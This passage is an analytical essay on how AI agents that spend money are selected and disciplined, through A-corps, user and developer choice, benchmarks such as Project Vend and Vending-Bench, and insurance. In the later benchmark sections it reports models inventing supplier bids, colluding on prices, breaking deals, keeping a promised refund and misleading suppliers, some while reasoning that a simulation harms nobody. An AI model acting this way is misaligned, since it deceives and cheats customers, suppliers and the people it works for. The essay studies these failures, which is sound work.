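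Wagman similarly suggests assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry set a precedent when it made companies that hadn't adopted chip cards pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade. But Wagman doubts that AI companies, card networks and shopping platforms will agree on such a rule for agents on their own, since each would prefer someone else to pay.

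Making the provider pay also works only if the provider has the money. A company with few assets could sell a careless agent, go bankrupt when the refund claims arrived, and leave the losses with users or card companies. Its owners could then form a new company and sell the same agent under another name.

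## AI agents that spend money: who selects them, and on what evidence

Any plan to discipline AI agents through companies faces the problem that an owner can bankrupt one company and start another with the same software. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes such a plan, in which humans would own an "Algorithmic Corporation," or A-corp, and AIs would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would give a digital key to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would treat any action taken with a valid key or permission as the company's own.

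The plan addresses the difficulty of telling AI agents apart. A single request may start many copies of several models, and most of the copies stop running when the job is done. If something goes wrong, a court may not be able to tell which AI caused it, or even how many there were. Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody needs to know, as long as the AIs have to act through companies that can run out of money.

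### Why companies with conflicting AIs would fail

Every AI needs computing power to run and resources to pursue its goal. Suppose two AIs with different goals both have full control of a company with 100 in the bank. If both wait, the money will grow to 120 and each can spend 60 on its own goal. If one waits while the other spends, the spender gets the whole 100. If both spend, each gets 50. Spending is better for each AI whatever the other does, because 100 is more than 60 and 50 is more than nothing. So both spend, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power that runs them.

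Arbel and colleagues expect most managing AIs to share full control only with AIs whose goals match their own. Companies whose managing AIs misjudge those goals run out of money. This selection leaves companies that behave like single agents, even if nobody has looked inside them.

Arbel and colleagues call a company "coherent" if it acts as if it had one fairly stable set of goals, which is a looser standard than the one in expected utility theory. Twenty copies of a model with the same cyclic preferences might not fight over the money, and their company might fail only if it met someone who exploited the cycle. The filter should therefore remove conflict between AIs more reliably than inconsistency within a single AI.

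### Does the filter survive limited liability?

Arbel and colleagues would start by giving owners limited liability. Owners could still lose their whole stake, and existing law can already hold them liable if they order something wrongful or negligently build a harmful system. The paper's authors argue that making owners pay for harm that no owner could practically have prevented deters nothing. Limited liability would also encourage people to use A-corps instead of agents that nobody can trace. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter rules if experience shows a need.

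Limited liability is compatible with the selection argument, because a company whose AIs waste its 100 in a fight is ruined whether or not the law protects the owner's house.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to take precautions against harming other people, because paying damages would use up money that their AIs need. But an A-corp with 100 in the bank, like any other company, has no such reason to avoid damages beyond the first 100. Unlimited liability would give the owner a reason to care about the rest, although the AIs would still have only the company's 100 to lose. Limited liability therefore weakens the filter that removes reckless companies, but not the one that removes conflicted companies.

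A company might also pursue one harmful goal consistently, behaving well for years until it was rich enough to act on it. Its record until then would be as misleading as that of Oz, the fund manager who collected fees by selling insurance against rare events. Arbel and colleagues answer that an A-corp at least accumulates wealth where authorities can see and confiscate it. They also think AIs with a lawful way to prosper would have less reason to break the rules.

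Selection is weaker still if the owner of a ruined company can cheaply start another. Suppose a company with capital of 10 earns its owner 3 a month, which the owner takes out. Each month there is a 10% chance that it causes 100 of harm, pays out its 10 and closes. The owner then puts 10 into a new company, pays a registration fee of 1 and installs the same AIs. Failures cost the owner an average of 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 a month, leaving a profit of 1.9, so the owner carries on. Other people lose an average of 9 a month. The owner would stop only if the capital and fee together exceeded 30.

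Arbel and colleagues discuss a related worry, that AIs will set up a separate company for every copy of themselves. They reply that registering and funding each company costs money, and that having so many would get in the way of the work. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an owner who runs one company at a time avoids the practical difficulty of managing many, and whether the expense deters such an owner depends on how high it is. Starting again may also be easier for an AI-run company than for an ordinary one. When a human firm fails, its staff scatter, but an owner could have the same AIs running a new company the same day.

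For the remaining cases, the A-corp proposal relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil, and would have them do so more readily because new companies will be so easy to create. Owners of A-corps would have to register their names, so a court could see that someone had already closed five companies. But a shop dealing with that person's sixth wouldn't ordinarily learn who owned it.

### How developers and users select agents now

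Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that today's AI agents can't own assets and that a human always holds the account. An agent therefore has no company to lose, and it can empty an account without going broke itself. To remove it, someone has to decide to stop using it.

Users and businesses select AI agents when they switch to another model, and developers do so when they train a new model and retire the old one. Arbel and colleagues expect both to continue alongside selection by financial ruin. They expect users to discover which models run companies well, and developers to build models less likely to bankrupt the companies they run.

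Ruin removes careless firms from a market one at a time, over years. A developer that replaces a careless model can change every account that uses it within days, though the new model may be better or worse. An unhappy user who drops the model removes it from only one account.

Exploitation is also more profitable when many agents share a model. Exploiting one company board's cyclic preferences is rarely worth the trouble. Suppose finding a similar flaw in an AI agent costs 5,000. If only one agent has the flaw, and its budget is 20, nobody will bother. If 10,000 accounts use the same model, each with a budget of 20, the flaw could be worth 200,000. The exploiter can also practice on their own copy first. Small budgets would limit each owner's loss, but someone could still profit by taking a little from every account.

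### Losses that one user can't see

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how hard it can be to notice a poor agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had AI agents trade their belongings for them. The agents interviewed their users, then bargained with one another for a week without asking for approval. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

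Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for research. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so these differences were sizable. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku.

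The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of the mixed versions and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the version with Opus and 11 the one with Haiku after seeing the results of both. Tossing a coin for each person would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. These were volunteers from one company trading for small sums, so people with more at stake might look more closely. But most users would have less evidence, because they would never see what another agent would have got for them.

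Even a careful user would struggle to find such a loss. Suppose an agent overpays by $2.50 on each purchase, its user makes four purchases a month, and the prices of comparable goods typically vary by about $10. After n purchases, chance moves the average price by about 10/√n. The overpayment stands out clearly once it is twice as large as that:

2.50 = 2 × 10/√n, which gives n = 64

The user would need 16 months to accumulate 64 purchases, and would have to know the usual price of each item. A company with records from 10,000 such users would have 64 purchases in a little over an hour.

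If that company developed the model, it can also fix the fault. But the company itself doesn't lose the $2.50, and customers won't leave over a loss they haven't noticed. Competition between developers therefore works better if someone openly compares their models, using money or something like it.

### An AI shopkeeper

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shopkeeper, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Under its instructions, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

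Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers talked it into giving discounts and free goods. Its largest fall in value came after it bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

The AI agent Claudius kept offering discounts even though it was losing money. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up almost all of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end its discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius could keep notes, but Anthropic lists learning and memory among the agent's main difficulties.

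Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without looking up what they cost. A shop that repeatedly sells cubes for less than it paid loses money on every round, much like the victim of a money pump. But a shopkeeper with coherent preferences could lose money in the same way, so these losses don't show that Claudius had cyclic preferences.

Anthropic's later *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a second phase, in which the shop did much better and weeks with a loss became rare. By then Anthropic had replaced the original model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The inventory system now showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers these compulsory procedures among the most useful changes. Because it made many changes together, and customers had also begun to tire of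 asking for discounts, the results don't show how much the newer models contributed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A principal who uses one copy of a model to check another may therefore miss the faults they share.

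Both AIs were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that American law forbids onion futures. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did more damage when Anthropic let them test the shop. Futurism reports that the agent there started with $1,000 and went broke buying things that included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

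Anthropic's own shop improved because people studied the losses and changed the model, its tools and its instructions. Claudius itself learned little from the losses, and bankruptcy didn't remove it, so the correction came through the principal.

### Did newer models lose less?

The shop was a single case, so repeated tests are a better guide to changes between models. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that helped run it, had operated seven real vending machines using six different models by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It also created a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the second version, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

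TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives results of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000.

Later models didn't always do better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a "membership." It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

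Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned too much. At its highest setting it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which filled its working memory and made it condense its records more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7, whatever the setting.

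By August the trend had reversed again, at least in a version of the test where several models run competing machines. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182. It did so partly by inventing bids from rival suppliers. The models could email one another and soon began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it.

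A high score can come partly from treating other people badly. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 and was more honest. It still fixed prices, but Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in other recent Claude models. Deception returned with Fable 5, which misled suppliers. In another set of simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A developer or user choosing between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on final balance alone would have picked Opus 4.7, the less honest model. The markets Alchian describes select firms in the same way, because they reward profit regardless of who bears the costs.

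The models might behave better in a real business, because they often recognized that they were in a simulation, and some reasoned that no real customer would suffer. Even so, the tests suggest that exploitability and imprudence don't disappear together, since an agent may become more willing to cheat others as it becomes harder to cheat.

Agents have become much better at running a business since the first shop, though there have been setbacks, such as Opus 4.8's vulnerability to fraudulent suppliers. Ordinary development explains this pattern better than the elimination of agents that went broke. The newer models didn't descend from agents that had survived bankruptcy, and nothing in these tests removed a model from use when it lost money. Developers trained each new model for many purposes at once, which may be why a particular skill, such as spotting fraudulent suppliers, could get worse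 between versions.

These tests also can't show whether cyclic preferences have become rarer, because a low balance may instead come from gullibility, poor memory or bad pricing. To find out, a tester would have to offer the agents a series of swaps, as experimenters did with people. It should be easier with AI agents than with people to tell whether one that stops trading has learned or run out of money. The tester could save a copy of the agent when it stops trading, give the copy more money and offer it the same swaps.

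### Insurers as selectors

An insurer that covers many agents could also compare them, and would lose money if it did so badly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when buying insurance reduces harm overall. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund the research.)

To counter the moral hazard they create, insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect customers, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. Suppose insurance alone would raise a company's expected harm from 10 a year to 13, but the insurer's demands reduce it by 5. Expected harm falls to 8, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If the demands reduced it by only 2, expected harm would be 11, higher than without insurance.

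Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. Those people can't punish the company by shopping elsewhere, and its managers may be too optimistic to take a rare disaster seriously. For the developers of the most advanced AI, Trout therefore favors compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes. Ideally, it would come from a single specialized insurer that the developers own jointly, because competing insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers. Trout would also bar developers from using pure captives, insurers that cover only the company that owns them, because a captive's money comes from the company it is supposed to discipline.

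Trout sees less to gain from insuring small risks and harm to customers, since customers already have reason to avoid bad products. But customers can respond only to losses they notice, and Project Deal suggests that they may miss quite large ones. Insurance might not help either, because policies often leave small losses with the policyholder.

For ordinary business agents, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose setting prices from an agent's trace, the record of every message it sends and every tool it uses. The same action may be harmless in a test program and disastrous in a bank's accounts, so they price each task separately for each customer. Their method scores each action mainly by whether anyone could undo it. It then estimates the average claim as

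p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the chance of a claim, v reflects how clearly the trace ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible that the customer pays first, C is the most the insurer will pay, and E means the average over possible losses. Suppose there is a 2% chance of losing 50,000, v is 0.9, the customer keeps 10%, the deductible is 1,000 and the limit is 20,000. The average claim is then 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 20,000 = 324. A loss of 15 would never exceed the deductible, so the insurer might never hear of it.

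In a simulated set of customers, this method reduced the average pricing error from about $17,700 per task to $569. With one price for everyone, low-risk customers had been overpaying by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial businesses paid up to $55,000 too little. Accurate prices would give the riskiest users a reason to change agents or stop using them. But the simulated losses came from the researchers' own rules, because insurers don't yet have a history of real claims. On 5,000 real records of coding agents, the risk score ranked a riskier run above a safer one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

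Xu and colleagues emphasize that even an accurate premium only moves a loss to someone else. Preventing the loss requires a control, such as pausing the agent for human review before it deletes a database. On 1,000 of the coding records, controls that responded to the trace cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by an estimated 72%. An insurer that can require such controls combines a cap on liability with a preventive cap on the loss itself.

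The method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because an insurer needs comparable records to learn from. A new version of the model can make those records misleading. If an insurer had used Opus 4.7's record to price cover against fraudulent suppliers, it would have charged far too little for Opus 4.8.

Sharing one model also undermines the usual advantage of insuring many customers, which is that unrelated losses average out. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 accounts that all use the same model. In a normal year claims average 10 per account, but there is a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that raises the average to 1,010. As the number of accounts grows, the variance of the average claim doesn't fall below

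0.01 × 0.99 × (1,010 − 10)² = 9,900

so the typical spread stays at about 99 per account. If the insurer charges the long-run average of 20, it collects 200,000 a year and usually pays out 100,000. After a faulty update it owes 10.1 million.

This insurer has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a faulty update, and until one arrives it looks profitable and skilled. If it has little capital and limited liability, it is in much the same position as Oz. Xu and colleagues suggest limits on cover, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) or a public fund for losses that hit everyone at once. A public fund would keep the insurer in business after a faulty update, but would also give it less reason to refuse cover for a fragile model.
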